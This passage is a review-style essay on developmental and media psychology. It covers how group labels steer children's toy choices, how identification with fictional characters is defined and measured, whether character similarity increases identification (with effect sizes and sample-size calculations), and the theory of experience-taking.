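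Robinson's results favour the norm explanation, because the labels influenced children who had nobody to copy. The only informant was the experimenter, who described both toys in the same way. Robinson also cites a 1972 study by Ross and Ross in which preschool children resisted a teacher's suggestion that they play with a toy for the other sex. A teacher is presumably a reliable informant about toys, but the children followed the norm instead.

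A boy who hears that boys like a toy may expect to like it too, which gives him a reason to choose it even when nobody is watching. Other people's reactions matter more if he thinks that boys ought to play with it. Two older experiments that Robinson reviews suggest that children do respond to an audience. In 1963 Hartup, Moore and Sager found that boys avoided girls' toys more when an adult was in the room. In 1979 Serbin and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds played with the other sex's toys more when alone than when a child of the other sex was beside them. Fear of disapproval therefore probably explains part of the effect of toy labels, and the children in Robinson's study might have followed the labels less closely in private.

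*Group conquers efficacy* describes a more direct test of the informant explanation. Preschoolers joined arbitrary groups and watched a demonstrator from each. The out-group demonstrator succeeded every time, while the in-group demonstrator failed half the time. Six-year-olds still tended to copy the in-group demonstrator, but four-year-olds did not. When both demonstrators belonged to the child's own group, children could choose the more successful one, so they could recognise the better method. The six-year-olds were evidently not using group membership just to judge competence. They may have thought the in-group demonstrator's method was how their group did things, or they may have wanted to side with their group. The results fit either explanation.

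Master and Walton's work suggests that children are motivated by what a group does as well as by belonging to it. In one of their experiments, children persisted longer at a puzzle if their group was one that did puzzles than if it had no stated purpose. Being in a group should feel much the same in both cases, so the children must also have cared about the group's activity. Master and colleagues think that children who value a group want to help it achieve its goals, an explanation that combines a norm with a wish to belong.

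Shutts and colleagues point out a similar uncertainty in their results. A girl may reason that she and Mary are both girls and so probably like the same things. Or she may just like girls, and therefore like whatever a girl recommends. Showing her one child at a time would at least reveal how much the effect depends on a direct contrast between a boy and a girl.

For infants, the informant explanation is hard to rule out. Zmyj, Buttelmann and colleagues (2010), in *The reliability of a model influences 14-month-olds' imitation*, found that infants' copying depended on whether they had seen the adult handle familiar objects competently. An adult who speaks a foreign language may seem less competent to an infant who cannot understand it. *Selective facial mimicry of native over foreign speakers in preverbal infants* raises the same possibility about 11-month-olds, who mimicked a native speaker's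 facial movements more than a foreign speaker's. As far as the infants could tell, the native speaker had named familiar objects correctly, so they may have mimicked her more because she seemed more useful, not because she seemed part of their group.

Some evidence from slightly older children also supports an explanation based on norms. According to *The effect of language on prosocial behaviors in preschool children*, two-year-olds associate a foreign language with a person who has used tools in an unconventional way. They seem to expect people who share a language to share customs too. An experiment in which a foreign speaker proved more competent than a native one could show whether younger infants have the same expectation.

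### When labels work

Labels had their clearest effects when the child knew that the label applied to them. Robinson's children were old enough to know their own sex, and 97% of the children in Master and colleagues' experiment remembered their group. Studies of toddlers give a less tidy picture of how much this knowledge matters:

- *The Acquisition of Gender Labels in Infancy* reports that children began to use words like "boy" and "girl" at about 19 months, and that those who used them showed a greater increase in gender-typed play.
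- In *The young child's gender schema*, a study of 48 children, those who learned the labels early behaved in more sex-typed ways at 27 months. But their parents had already reacted more strongly to sex-typed play at 18 months, which could have caused both.
- *Gender labeling and the adoption of gender role behaviors* found that children who could apply the labels were more likely to play with their own sex, but no more likely to choose sex-typed toys.
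- *Does social categorization affect toddlers' play preferences?* describes an attempt to teach toddlers labels for sex or age. They learned the words, but the teaching had no overall effect on their play.

Knowing a label may therefore be necessary for following it without being enough to change behaviour.

The category also has to be salient, or stand out in the situation. Shutts and colleagues put a boy next to a girl and had them disagree, which made sex easy to notice. They also describe an experiment by Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) in which adults read statements by black and white men from two rival teams. When the teams wore different coloured shirts, the adults were more likely to confuse men on the same team than men of the same race. A temporary label can evidently displace a lifelong one if it is a better guide to who is on whose side.

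Finally, the behaviour has to appear typical of the group. The statement "This toy is for boys" conveys this, as did the stated activity of Master and Walton's puzzle group. However, Master and colleagues cite experiments by Cimpian in which children became less motivated when adults linked a group to a fixed ability at a task. A child may try harder after hearing that the green group does puzzles, but give up sooner after hearing that the group is naturally good at them.

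## What identification with a character is and how it is measured

Unlike a child's sex or age group, identification with a character happens only while a person follows a story. Researchers mostly learn about it by asking people afterwards, so its definition matters a lot, and psychologists have used the word in very different ways.

### From Freud to Cohen

Sigmund Freud used "identification" for a process in which children form their personalities by taking on features of other people, especially their parents. He also considered it a defence mechanism, according to *Identification with Media Characters Across the Lifespan*. In 1957, Eleanor Maccoby and William Wilson applied the idea to films. In their definition, quoted in *Player-Avatar Identification*, the viewer "in fantasy, puts himself in the place of a character". This is closer to the modern meaning because it describes something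 that happens during the film, not a lasting change in personality.

The philosopher Richard Wollheim distinguished two ways of imagining a scene. Central imagining is imagining it from someone's point of view, with their thoughts and feelings. Acentral imagining is imagining it from no one's point of view. If Ruth imagines Olga's climb centrally, she imagines the rock in front of her face and the next hold just out of reach, whereas if she imagines it acentrally, she imagines a woman on a cliff.

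Most media researchers now cite the definition of identification in Jonathan Cohen's *Defining Identification* (2001). Cohen contrasted identification with spectatorship, in which viewers keep their distance from events. A viewer who identifies "assumes the identity, goals, and perspective of a character" and shares the character's emotions. If Ruth, a twelve-year-old in a cinema, identifies with Olga, a climber in the film, she trusts a rope when Olga does. Cohen added that viewers who identify become less aware of themselves, so while Ruth is absorbed in reaching the next hold, she isn't thinking about her age or the cinema.

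Researchers don't fully understand how the shared perspective, emotions and goals affect one another, as Tukachinsky Forster explains in the review chapter *Character Engagement and Identification*. Some theorists think viewers first imagine a character's circumstances and then feel the matching emotion. Others think viewers may first catch the emotion from an actor's face and only then adopt the character's goals.

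### Liking, transportation and parasocial relationships

If Ruth filled in the usual questionnaires about Olga, she would rate statements or answer questions like these:

| Response | Typical item |
|---|---|
| Identification | I could feel what Olga was feeling. |
| Transportation | I was absorbed in the story. |
| Perceived similarity | Olga is like me. |
| Liking | How much do you like Olga, from 1 to 10? |
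| Parasocial relationship | I like to imagine that I know Olga. |
| Wishful identification | Olga is the sort of person I want to be. |

Unlike liking and parasocial relationships, identification doesn't require Ruth to regard Olga as another person. Sanders notes in *Identification with Characters in Narratives* that people can identify even with antagonists. But a good opinion of a character makes identification more likely. In 2010, Nurit Tal-Or and Cohen told some viewers that the man in a film was a devoted husband and others that he was a compulsive adulterer. Both groups then watched the same film, and those who expected a devoted husband identified with him more.

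Transportation is harder to separate from identification. Ruth could be so absorbed in the film's world that she almost feels the cold, without imagining herself in any one climber's place. Tal-Or and Cohen tried to change transportation separately by telling viewers about an event in either the character's future or his past. Knowing about a future event was meant to create suspense. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* (Van Krieken, Hoeken and Sanders, 2017) reports that the two kinds of information had independent effects, one on identification and the other on transportation.

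In ordinary reading, however, identification and transportation usually occur together. Tukachinsky Forster describes a 2014 study by Shedlosky-Shoemaker and colleagues in which scores for the two had a correlation of 0.74. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so either score could predict more than half of the variation in the other. A reader with a high identification score was therefore probably also absorbed in the story as a whole, and researchers who measure only identification may attribute effects of transportation to identification.

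### The questionnaires

Cohen's scale has ten items. Respondents rate how far they agree that they understood events much as the character did, knew why the character acted in certain ways, felt the character's emotions, and wanted the character to succeed. Some of the original items concerned absorption in the programme, and Tal-Or and Cohen later tried to separate these from the rest. *"Identifying with a character" but "embodying an avatar"* (Kukshinov and Bowman, 2026) describes the resulting five-item version as covering understanding of the character, events and motives, along with empathy. Researchers average the answers into one score, so a viewer who understood a character perfectly but felt little can get the same score as one who shared the character's terror without following her reasons.

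In 1998, Juan José Igartua and Darío Páez published a 17-item identification scale known as the EDI. Viewers rate, for example, whether they felt involved in the characters' emotions, tried to see things from the characters' point of view, and felt as if they were one of the characters. Some items cover whether viewers thought they resembled the characters or wanted to be like them, which other researchers would call perceived similarity and wishful identification. To test the scale, Igartua and Páez told some people to identify with the characters in film clips and others to observe from a distance. The two groups' scores differed, as they should if the scale measures identification, but people told to identify may also report doing so because the researchers seem to expect it.

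*Impact of interactivity on identification with characters in fiction* (2010) later used the EDI with 310 people who watched a film either in the normal way or in a version that let them choose what happened. Those who chose scored higher. But a viewer who decides a character's fate is acting more like an author than like the character, so the higher scores may reflect general involvement rather than identification.

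Huang and colleagues developed a newer scale of 12 items because they thought the field lacked a properly validated one. In their first study, with 224 people, they used exploratory factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of items to which people tend to give similar answers. They found four groups:

- merging, or feeling at one with the character
- perspective-taking
- understanding
- emotional involvement

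They then tested this structure on 191 other people. They report that a model in which all four factors reflect one general factor, identification, fit well and was simpler than one that treated the four as merely related. A third study, with 290 people from more varied backgrounds, compared answers about two stories. The same factors appeared for both, and the items were related to them in the same way. However, people with the same level of identification gave different average answers to some items depending on the story, so comparing scores between stories needs some care.

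A good fit means that people's answers follow the proposed pattern, but it doesn't establish that people who scored high on merging actually merged with a character. Researchers can still use the separate factors to check whether an effect depends on merging or only on understanding the character.

The Character Recognizability Scale measures the deep-level similarity that viewers notice between themselves and a character, which Żerebecki and colleagues regard as a possible cause of identification. All 20 items begin with "I recognize". Five are about personality, such as recognising a character's weaknesses as one's own, eight are about attitudes and ways of thinking, and seven are about experiences. The researchers developed the scale with 219 students in the Netherlands and tested it again with 247 Americans.

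In the student sample, scores correlated at 0.72 with perceived similarity, 0.57 with wishful identification, 0.41 with parasocial relationships and 0.38 with liking. The scale therefore seems to measure likeness more than general enthusiasm for a character. But the researchers asked participants to think of a positive and memorable LGBTQ character, so they did not test the scale on characters whom viewers disliked or barely remembered. They also didn't measure identification in Cohen's sense, so these results can't show whether noticing such likenesses leads to it.

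### The trouble with asking afterwards

If identification reduces self-awareness, the people who identify most strongly may be the least able to notice it. They also normally answer questions about it only after the story ends. Ruth might remember the fear, but she would have to work out later whether she had shared Olga's fear or been afraid for her. A single score at the end can't distinguish a viewer who identified moderately throughout from one who identified intensely for five minutes.

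In 2018, Marisa Bortolussi and colleagues interrupted people at various points in a story to question them, and this changed the identification they reported at the end. Tukachinsky Forster concludes that asking such questions during reading makes the measure less valid.

People may also give the answers they think suit them. In several studies, men reported identifying more with male characters, while women reported identifying with characters of both sexes. This could be a real difference, or men could be reluctant to say that they felt like a woman. Research on frightening films suggests such reluctance is at least possible. Men report less fear than women, but the gap is smaller when researchers measure bodily signs of fear.

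A more basic difficulty is that viewers can agree with some of the items without identifying with the character. A viewer can understand why a character acts as she does without adopting her point of view. Van Krieken and colleagues separate recognising a character's state of mind from adopting it, and items about understanding may measure only the first. Wanting a character to succeed isn't conclusive evidence of identification either, because it may reflect liking. In a 2016 study by Richard Gerrig and colleagues, people who liked a character more were also more likely to root for them.

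Many researchers haven't measured identification as they defined it. Beavon (2024) reviewed 145 studies in *Untwisting the Rope of Character Identification*. In 86 of them, researchers defined identification in Cohen's full sense, as shared perspective, goals and emotions, but in only 59 of those 86 did they also measure it that way. In another seven studies, researchers measured it that way but defined it differently or less fully. The rest used measures of liking, perceived similarity and parasocial relationships, among other things. A claim that identification makes people copy a character may therefore be based on evidence that they copy characters they like, so readers have to check the questionnaire to know what was measured.

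### Language, reaction times and brain scans

Van Krieken and colleagues proposed avoiding these problems by changing the wording of a story and measuring readers' mental and physical responses. They divided identification into six parts: adopting a character's position in space and time, perceptions, thoughts, moral outlook, emotions and actions. They expected each part to depend on particular features of language. For instance, "The sunlight hurt her eyes" should encourage readers to imagine what the character perceives, and "she wondered" should draw them into her thoughts.

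Each part would also have its own test. Readers who had adopted a character's position should be quicker to retrace her route through a virtual version of the setting. Skin conductance and heart rate could indicate emotion, and facial expressions could help show whether a reader shares the character's feeling or responds with sympathy. For moral outlook, the researchers suggested the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key. Gabriel and Young (2011), in *Becoming a vampire without being bitten*, had already given such a test to people who had read about vampires or wizards. These readers sorted words like "myself" together with words like "fangs" or "potions", and faster sorting indicated a closer association with vampires or wizards.

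The proposal is a research programme rather than a set of results, although van Krieken and colleagues cite one earlier finding that supports it. Readers identified more with a character, both emotionally and cognitively, when the text referred to her with pronouns instead of nouns, but they did not adopt her position in space and time any more strongly. The physical measures are also ambiguous, because a fast heartbeat could mean that Ruth feels Olga's fear, that she is afraid for Olga, or that she is reacting to the film's loudness.

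Researchers can also study the language that readers produce. In *Concreteness and Abstractness as Causes and Effects of Identification with Media Characters* (2024), stronger identification was associated with more concrete thoughts about the character and about the readers themselves. Their concreteness could become a useful indirect measure of identification, but it may reflect how vividly readers imagined the whole story.

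Timothy Broom, Robert Chavez and Dylan Wagner (2021) ran the best-known brain-imaging study, which Neuroscience News describes in *What Happens in Your Brain When You 'Lose Yourself' in Fiction*. They scanned 19 fans of the television series *Game of Thrones* as the fans judged whether traits described themselves, nine of their friends and nine characters from the series. They focused on the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds strongly when people think about themselves. Fans who generally tended to identify with characters had more similar activity there when they thought about themselves and when they thought about the characters. The link was stronger for the characters they felt closest to and liked best.

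Broom and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that people incorporate characters into their idea of themselves. But 19 people is a small sample for comparing individuals. For example, a correlation of 0.5 in a sample that size has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.78. The fans also judged traits in the scanner rather than watching the series, so the study did not observe identification as it happened. Wagner told Scientific American, in *Parasocial Relationships Can Tell Us a Lot about the Social Brain*, that the trait score combined two measures, people's tendency to identify with characters and how easily stories transported them.

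Even a precise result would not be a specific sign of identification, because activity in this part of the brain has several possible meanings. *Perspective taking in the human brain* reports that the same region is active when people think about others who seem similar to them, so the fans may have felt that they resembled their favourite characters. *The science of story characters*, a review of imaging research, also links the wider medial prefrontal cortex to moral evaluation and emotional engagement.

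### Do readers merge with characters or watch them?

Cohen's definition implies that a viewer at least partly becomes the character. The psychologist and novelist Keith Oatley also thinks that readers can enter a story by merging with a character, though they can instead stay outside as unseen observers. In the strongest version of this view, called experience-taking, readers temporarily put aside their own identity.

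Philosophers such as Noël Carroll and Matthew Kieran disagree. They hold that audiences mainly respond to characters as other people, through sympathy, and that imagining events acentrally (from no character's point of view) is enough for this. Giovannelli's *In and Out* calls this the "onlooker view". Aertsen (2017) reports that most film theorists who draw on cognitive psychology also give priority to sympathy.

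A good argument for the onlooker view is that audiences can feel different emotions from the character. When a character grieves for her husband, the audience usually feels pity for her, which she does not feel for herself. Audiences also often know more than the character does. According to the film scholar Ed Tan, film makes merging with a character especially difficult because the camera rarely shows events through one person's eyes and viewers have little access to a character's thoughts. He thinks viewers mostly feel the emotions of a witness.

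Cohen and Oatley don't need to claim that viewers merge with a character throughout a film, which is the idea these arguments count against. Ruth could share Olga's determination on one ledge and worry about her on the next. Karen Dill-Shackleford and colleagues described this kind of alternation in a 2015 study of social media posts by fans of the series *Mad Men*. Novels also give readers far more access to a character's thoughts than most films do.

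Coplan (2004) takes a position between the two in *Empathic Engagement with Narrative Fictions*. She complains that "identification" and "empathy" are both vague terms, and argues that readers can take up a character's perspective and share the character's feelings while still knowing that they are separate people. This would account for many of the results that researchers cite as evidence of merging. One common measure of merging asks people which of several pairs of circles, overlapping to different degrees, best represents them and another person. But *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing* describes an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people chose more overlap after simply being told to empathise with a fictional character. Overlapping circles may therefore just be a natural way to express closeness.

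Shedlosky-Shoemaker and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that identification is mainly merging. Identification scores correlated at only 0.46 with a measure of merging, compared with 0.74 for transportation. Tukachinsky Forster suggests that merging is one part of identification. The evidence that people share a character's perspective and feelings is therefore better than the evidence that they lose track of who they are.

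Scenes in which the audience knows more than the character, such as the one where Olga hasn't seen the storm, would be a better test. A viewer who has fully merged with her should stay calm, while an onlooker should be afraid for her. Researchers could record viewers' faces and heart rates at that moment instead of asking them whether they had forgotten themselves.

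## Whether a more similar character produces more identification

Many media researchers expect people to identify more with characters who resemble them. Igartua and Guerrero-Martín (2022), in *Personal Migrant Stories as Persuasive Devices*, call this the similarity–identification hypothesis and apply it to demographic, social and psychological resemblance. The hypothesis is plausible because a reader whose life resembles the character's presumably has less to imagine. It matters in practice because a health campaign could easily change its protagonist's age or job to suit its audience.

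### Why surveys can't settle it

Researchers usually measure perceived similarity, also called homophily, by asking readers whether a character thinks like them, behaves like them or has a similar background. *Hey, that could be me* (Ooms, Hoeks and Jansen, 2019) cites several studies in which people who rated a character as more similar to themselves also reported more identification.

The correlation could arise because feeling similar to a character makes people identify with them, but identifying with a character could also make them seem similar. Suppose twelve-year-old Ruth has just spent two hours sharing the fears and plans of Olga, a climber. If a researcher then asks whether Olga thinks like her, Ruth may well say yes because she has been thinking Olga's thoughts. Or Ruth may like Olga and so give generous answers to questions about both similarity and identification. Researchers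 normally ask these questions together after the story, so the timing does not help to separate the explanations.

Experimenters can avoid some of this by varying the character and randomly assigning readers to versions. The hypothesis requires that the shared attribute make people feel similar to the character, and that feeling similar make them identify with the character. Experimenters control only the attribute, so an experiment can fail at either step.

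### Experiments with sex, nationality, age and city

In *Does Character Similarity Increase Identification and Persuasion?*, Cohen, Weimann-Saks and Mazor-Tregerman (2018) first varied a protagonist's sex and nationality, after checking that both were important to how participants saw themselves. Participants who shared these attributes with the protagonist did not feel more similar to the protagonist, identify more or find the story more persuasive. In a second study, the researchers varied age and city of residence, which were central to the plot, and again found no effects. They called the results surprising, given the earlier research. The results suggest that changing a character's demographic details may not increase identification, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if people did feel more similar.

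A larger project addressed the first point. Igartua, González-Vázquez and Arcila-Calderón (2022), in *The Effect of Similarity with a Transitional Role Model*, made a short film without dialogue about a person who dislikes immigrants, gets trapped in a lift and changes their mind when an immigrant neighbour comes to help. They filmed 16 versions for each of three countries, varying the protagonist's sex, age, employment status and education. Each viewer saw a protagonist who matched them on all four traits or differed on all four. For instance, an unemployed young woman with little education saw either a protagonist like herself or a middle-aged, well-educated man with a job.

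The table shows the average scores, with perceived similarity on a scale from 1 to 7 and identification on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Country | Viewers | Perceived similarity: different protagonist | Perceived similarity: matching protagonist | Identification: different protagonist | Identification: matching protagonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 286 | 3.42 | 4.42 | 2.68 | 2.83 |
| Italy | 295 | 3.65 | 4.45 | 2.92 | 2.96 |
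| Spain | 294 | 3.40 | 4.48 | 2.83 | 2.73 |

Matching the protagonist to the viewer had a large effect on perceived similarity (d between about 0.6 and 0.9) but no significant effect on identification in any country. In Spain, viewers identified slightly less with the matching protagonist.

Igartua and colleagues nevertheless concluded that matching increased identification indirectly, through perceived similarity. Their estimate multiplies two numbers. In Spain, matching raised perceived similarity by 1.07 points. Among people who saw the same kind of protagonist, those who scored one point higher on perceived similarity scored 0.32 points higher on identification. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.34. But viewers of the matching protagonist actually scored 0.10 lower on identification, so matching must also have reduced identification by 0.44 in some other way:

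0.34 − 0.44 = −0.10

There is no obvious reason why sharing a protagonist's age and education would make people identify so much less. A simpler explanation is that viewers who identified with the protagonist for other reasons also rated the protagonist as more similar, in which case the 0.32 is not a causal effect. The calculation assumes that the influence runs from similarity to identification, so it cannot be evidence for that direction.

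One defence of the hypothesis is that the similarity questions in this study covered sex, age, employment, living conditions and education. High scores therefore show that viewers noticed the match, but not necessarily that they felt any kinship.

Changing how similar a character is to readers can also change other parts of the story. De Graaf, Sanders and Hoeken (2016), in *Characteristics of narrative interventions and health effects*, reviewed health stories and found eight experiments that compared similar with dissimilar characters. The similar character was more persuasive in two, the dissimilar character in two, and four found no difference. In one of the experiments that favoured the dissimilar character, McKinley presented the protagonist as either a typical college student or an orphan raised by his older brother. The reviewers point out that the orphan was also more of an underdog,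 and that readers may have felt for him for that reason.

### Young and old cancer patients

Ooms and colleagues chose attributes that mattered to the story. Their 582 participants were students (average age 21) and adults over 40 (average age 57). Each read a story of about 500 words in which a patient regrets not checking for cancer. The patient was either Anna, who had breast cancer, or Jan, who had testicular cancer, and was either a 22-year-old student or a 50-year-old working parent. Age matters to both diseases because breast cancer mostly affects older women and testicular cancer mostly affects young men.

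These were the average scores, all on scales from 1 to 7:

| Readers | Patient | Perceived similarity | Identification | Compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Aged 22 | 4.16 | 4.91 | 5.79 |
| Students | Aged 50 | 3.05 | 4.48 | 5.61 |
| Older adults | Aged 22 | 3.02 | 4.55 | 5.50 |
| Older adults | Aged 50 | 2.98 | 4.04 | 4.80 |

As the hypothesis predicts, the students felt more similar to the patient of their own age and identified more with that patient (d ≈ 0.4). The older adults felt no more similar to one patient than the other, but they still identified more with the younger one, by about as much as the students did.

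The researchers suggest three possible explanations: some of the older adults had children in their early twenties, people find serious illness more shocking in the young, or people over 40 tend to think of themselves as younger than they are. The compassion scores favour the first two. These scores are also a reason to doubt the measure, because pity for a sick young person is an onlooker's response. A parent upset by Anna's story might agree that they "could feel the emotions" she showed even if they never took her point of view.

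Age may not explain the students' result either. The 22-year-old patient studied law and had a small room in the centre of Groningen. The student participants all attended the University of Groningen, so they shared an occupation, a city and a way of life with the patient as well as an age. The 50-year-old patient had a family, an office job and a detached house in a village, which many people between 40 and 78 do not have. This may be why the older adults felt no more similar to the patient in their own age group.

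Ooms and colleagues found that sharing the patient's sex made no significant difference to identification, though they used a strict threshold of 1% and the averages differed slightly in the expected direction. Among students, the average was 4.86 for a patient of the reader's own sex and 4.53 for a patient of the other sex. The weak effect is surprising because the patient's sex also determined the disease, so women who read about Jan were reading about a cancer they could not get.

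### Two meta-analyses

According to Igartua and colleagues, Riva Tukachinsky's 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, found that demographic similarity increased perceived similarity but had no significant effect on identification. Igartua's group later found the same pattern in three experiments of their own. A 2024 meta-analysis by Chen, Dong and Wang estimated the effect of similarity on identification at d = 0.14. The effect was largest for attributes that people choose, such as occupation.

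These conclusions are compatible, though they sound opposed. A non-significant result doesn't mean the effect is zero, and the later researchers had another ten years of experiments to draw on. Tukachinsky's conclusion was also specifically about demographic similarity, whereas Chen, Dong and Wang found the largest effects for attributes like occupation.

The effect is small in either case. If d is 0.14, the average person who reads about a similar character identifies with the character more strongly than about 56% of the people who read about a dissimilar one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

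### How many people an experiment needs

An effect this small is difficult to detect. The power of an experiment is the chance that it will produce a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. If d is 0.14, this gives:

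n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0196 = 800

The experiment therefore needs about 1,600 people in total. An effect half as large would require four times as many, because the formula divides by d squared.

None of the experiments in the table below had a sample close to large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.14 on identification. The last column shows each experiment's approximate chance of detecting an effect of that size by comparing two equal groups at the 5% threshold. The table includes three experiments that are discussed again below: Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders (2016), *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*; De Graaf (2014), *The effectiveness of adaptation of the protagonist in narrative impact*; and Guerrero-Martín and Igartua (2021), *Reduction of prejudice toward unaccompanied foreign minors through audiovisual narratives*.

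| Experiment | People | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeken and colleagues, each of two studies | 120 | 12% |
| De Graaf | 220 | 18% |
| Igartua and colleagues, each of three countries | about 290 | 22% |
| Igartua and Guerrero-Martín | 443 | 31% |
| Guerrero-Martín and Igartua | 500 | 35% |
| Ooms and colleagues | 582 | 39% |

If the true effect were 0.14 in all nine tests, we would expect only about two to give a significant result. A small effect would therefore produce a few positive findings among many null ones, even if nothing important differed between the experiments.

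Igartua and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 212 people per country, assuming a d of 0.39 from a meta-analysis of how much stories change attitudes. But that is the effect of a whole story, and changing the protagonist's age or education is likely to matter much less. Even the combined data from all three countries don't settle the question. The average effect on identification was about 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.16, which only just includes 0.14.

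Small samples also inflate the effects reported in positive findings. With 60 people in each group, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.36 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.14, any significant result in the right direction will be at least two and a half times that size.

But the students and older adults in the cancer experiment differed in opposite directions, by far more than chance would produce (p < 0.001). An average effect of 0.14 could therefore hide larger effects that depend on the reader and the story.

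### Relevance to the plot

One common suggestion is that a shared attribute affects identification only if it is relevant to the story. Ruth and Olga both grew up in a flat town, and this might affect Ruth more if the film is about Olga's difficulty learning to climb there.

Two experiments by Chen, Bell and Taylor, which Ooms and colleagues describe, seem to fit. In both, students read about a protagonist who shared their age and sex or differed in both. The similar protagonist had a positive effect when the story was about a caffeine overdose, but not when it was about type 2 diabetes. Students may see caffeine as a danger for people of their age and diabetes as a problem for older people. But the experiments were otherwise so alike that the difference could also be luck. If an effect is small, often only one of two such experiments will find it.

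Relevance may help, but more direct tests count against it as a full explanation. Cohen and colleagues made age and city central to their second story and still found no effect on identification. In the cancer stories, sex was highly relevant, yet it affected students' identification less than age did.

Cohen and colleagues also thought that a long story might weaken a subtle effect of similarity, because readers become absorbed whoever the story is about, so Ooms and colleagues kept theirs to 500 words. If the idea is right, similarity should matter less in novels and feature films than in the brief texts that researchers tend to use.

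### Self-referencing

Similarity might affect people without making them identify with a character. It might instead lead them to relate the story to themselves, which is called self-referencing. For example, they might remember a similar experience or wonder whether the same thing could happen to them. If a shot of Olga's street reminds Ruth of her own, Ruth may spend the next minute thinking about home. The film has affected her, but during that minute she isn't seeing anything from Olga's point of view.

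De Graaf tested the effect of similarity with 220 people and a story about a protagonist with a disease. The protagonist's living situation, in student housing or elsewhere, matched that of some readers but not others. Readers with a similar protagonist believed they were more at risk of the disease and more able to cope with its symptoms. They also related the story to themselves more, and a statistical analysis suggested that this accounted for the effect on their beliefs. Similarity did not affect how much readers identified with the protagonist.

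This result is easy to explain without assuming any special bond with the character. If someone in student housing gets a disease, other people in student housing have reason to think they could get it too. Bandura's account of motivation also predicts this result.

But self-referencing doesn't reconcile all the findings. In the cancer experiment, students identified more with the patient of their own age but did not relate the story to themselves significantly more (3.93 against 3.63), the reverse of De Graaf's pattern. Ooms and colleagues also found that self-referencing was associated with fear but did not predict readers' attitudes or intentions. Perhaps sharing a living situation makes readers think about their own risk, while sharing a stage of life makes it easier to imagine being the character. Two experiments with different stories aren't enough to tell, and a better test would vary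 both kinds of similarity in the same story.

### Chosen and inborn attributes

People choose their occupation, at least to some extent, but they can't choose their age and usually don't choose their sex. Their choice of occupation partly reflects their interests and values, and the work then gives them knowledge and experiences in common. In Żerebecki and colleagues' terms, a shared occupation is often a sign of deep-level similarity, whereas a shared sex is a surface-level similarity, since two people of the same sex can have very different personalities.

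Hoeken and colleagues ran two studies on how identification depends on occupational similarity and on story perspective, meaning the character through whose eyes readers follow events. In each study, 120 people read a story about a professional in conflict with another character, told by one of the two. The professional was a lawyer in one study, where half the readers were law students, and a family doctor in the other, where half were medical students. The readers' field of study and the story's perspective both influenced identification in both studies.

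The evidence about perspective is better than the evidence about similarity, because the researchers could assign which version people read but not which subject they studied. Besides being more similar to a lawyer than other students are, law students understand what is at stake in a legal dispute and may have sided with lawyers before the experiment began. Medical students probably find it easier to follow a doctor's reasoning, and that alone could raise their score on a questionnaire that asks about understanding the character.

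The same problem affects the finding by Chen, Dong and Wang that chosen attributes have larger effects. Experiments on occupation may differ from experiments on sex or age in their stories, readers and measures, and a meta-analyst cannot assign these at random. Still, the finding would explain some otherwise odd results, such as the Groningen students' response to a fellow student, if studying mattered rather than being 22. The film about the immigrant neighbour is at most weak evidence against the finding, because the researchers matched viewers on employment status, and two people without jobs may have chosen very different kinds of work.

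### First-person voice

Igartua and Guerrero-Martín suspected that similarity increases identification only if the character tells the story. They gave 443 Spaniards a text about Alina, a 30-year-old Romanian who had moved to Spain four years earlier. In the high-similarity versions, she felt almost Spanish, shared most Spaniards' values, liked the food and spoke the language well. In the low-similarity versions, she didn't feel Spanish, had different values and spoke the language poorly. Alina told the story in half of the versions, and a narrator told it in the others.

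Similarity raised identification by 0.27 points on a five-point scale (d ≈ 0.3) when Alina told her own story, but had essentially no effect when a narrator told it. The researchers argue that first-person narration gives readers access to a character's inner life. They expected this result partly because Kaufman and Libby (2012) had found a similar one using stories about students from the reader's own or another university.

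This evidence is weaker than it looks. The claim depends on the difference between the two effects, which was only just significant (p = 0.041). Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size, so 443 is a small sample for this purpose. The two versions of Alina also differed in more than similarity. The researchers note that the versions may have differed in how far she had adapted to Spain. Spanish readers might also simply prefer a newcomer who praises the country to one who says "I don't feel Spanish", and the remark could seem more of a rejection when Alina makes it herself.

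A second experiment did not repeat the finding. Guerrero-Martín and Igartua showed 500 people video testimonies about young migrants who had arrived without their parents, again varying similarity and who told the story. Similarity had no greater effect on identification when the story was in the first person. Video may give viewers a sense of the person in either version, so first-person narration would add less. The cancer stories also count against the idea, because Anna and Jan always spoke for themselves and the older readers still identified less with the patient in their own age group.

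Identification may depend more on who tells the story than on similarity to the audience. The first-person videos were associated with more identification in general, and when a story's perspective changed from a lawyer to the lawyer's opponent, readers' identification shifted to the opponent too. Tukachinsky's meta-analysis likewise found that changing a story's literary qualities had large effects on identification, but changing the protagonist's demographic similarity to the audience did not.

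## Experience-taking and changes in the reader's self-concept

Igartua and Guerrero-Martín expected similarity to matter more in first-person stories partly because of an earlier experiment on voting, one of six studies in *Changing Beliefs and Behavior Through Experience-Taking* (Kaufman and Libby, 2012). Kaufman and Libby proposed that, beyond sharing a character's feelings, readers sometimes put aside their own identity, go through the story as though they were the character, and keep some of the character's traits or attitudes afterwards. They called this experience-taking.

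### How experience-taking works

Suppose Ruth reads a novel narrated by Olga, the climber. On Kaufman and Libby's account, Ruth's self-concept (her beliefs about what she is like) first becomes less accessible, so facts such as her age and her dislike of heights no longer come readily to mind. This makes it easier for her to simulate Olga's thoughts, feelings and decisions as her own. When she closes the book, she has in a sense just experienced being determined on a rock face, and she may now think of herself as more determined. She doesn't have to admire Olga or want to be like her, as she would in wishful identification.

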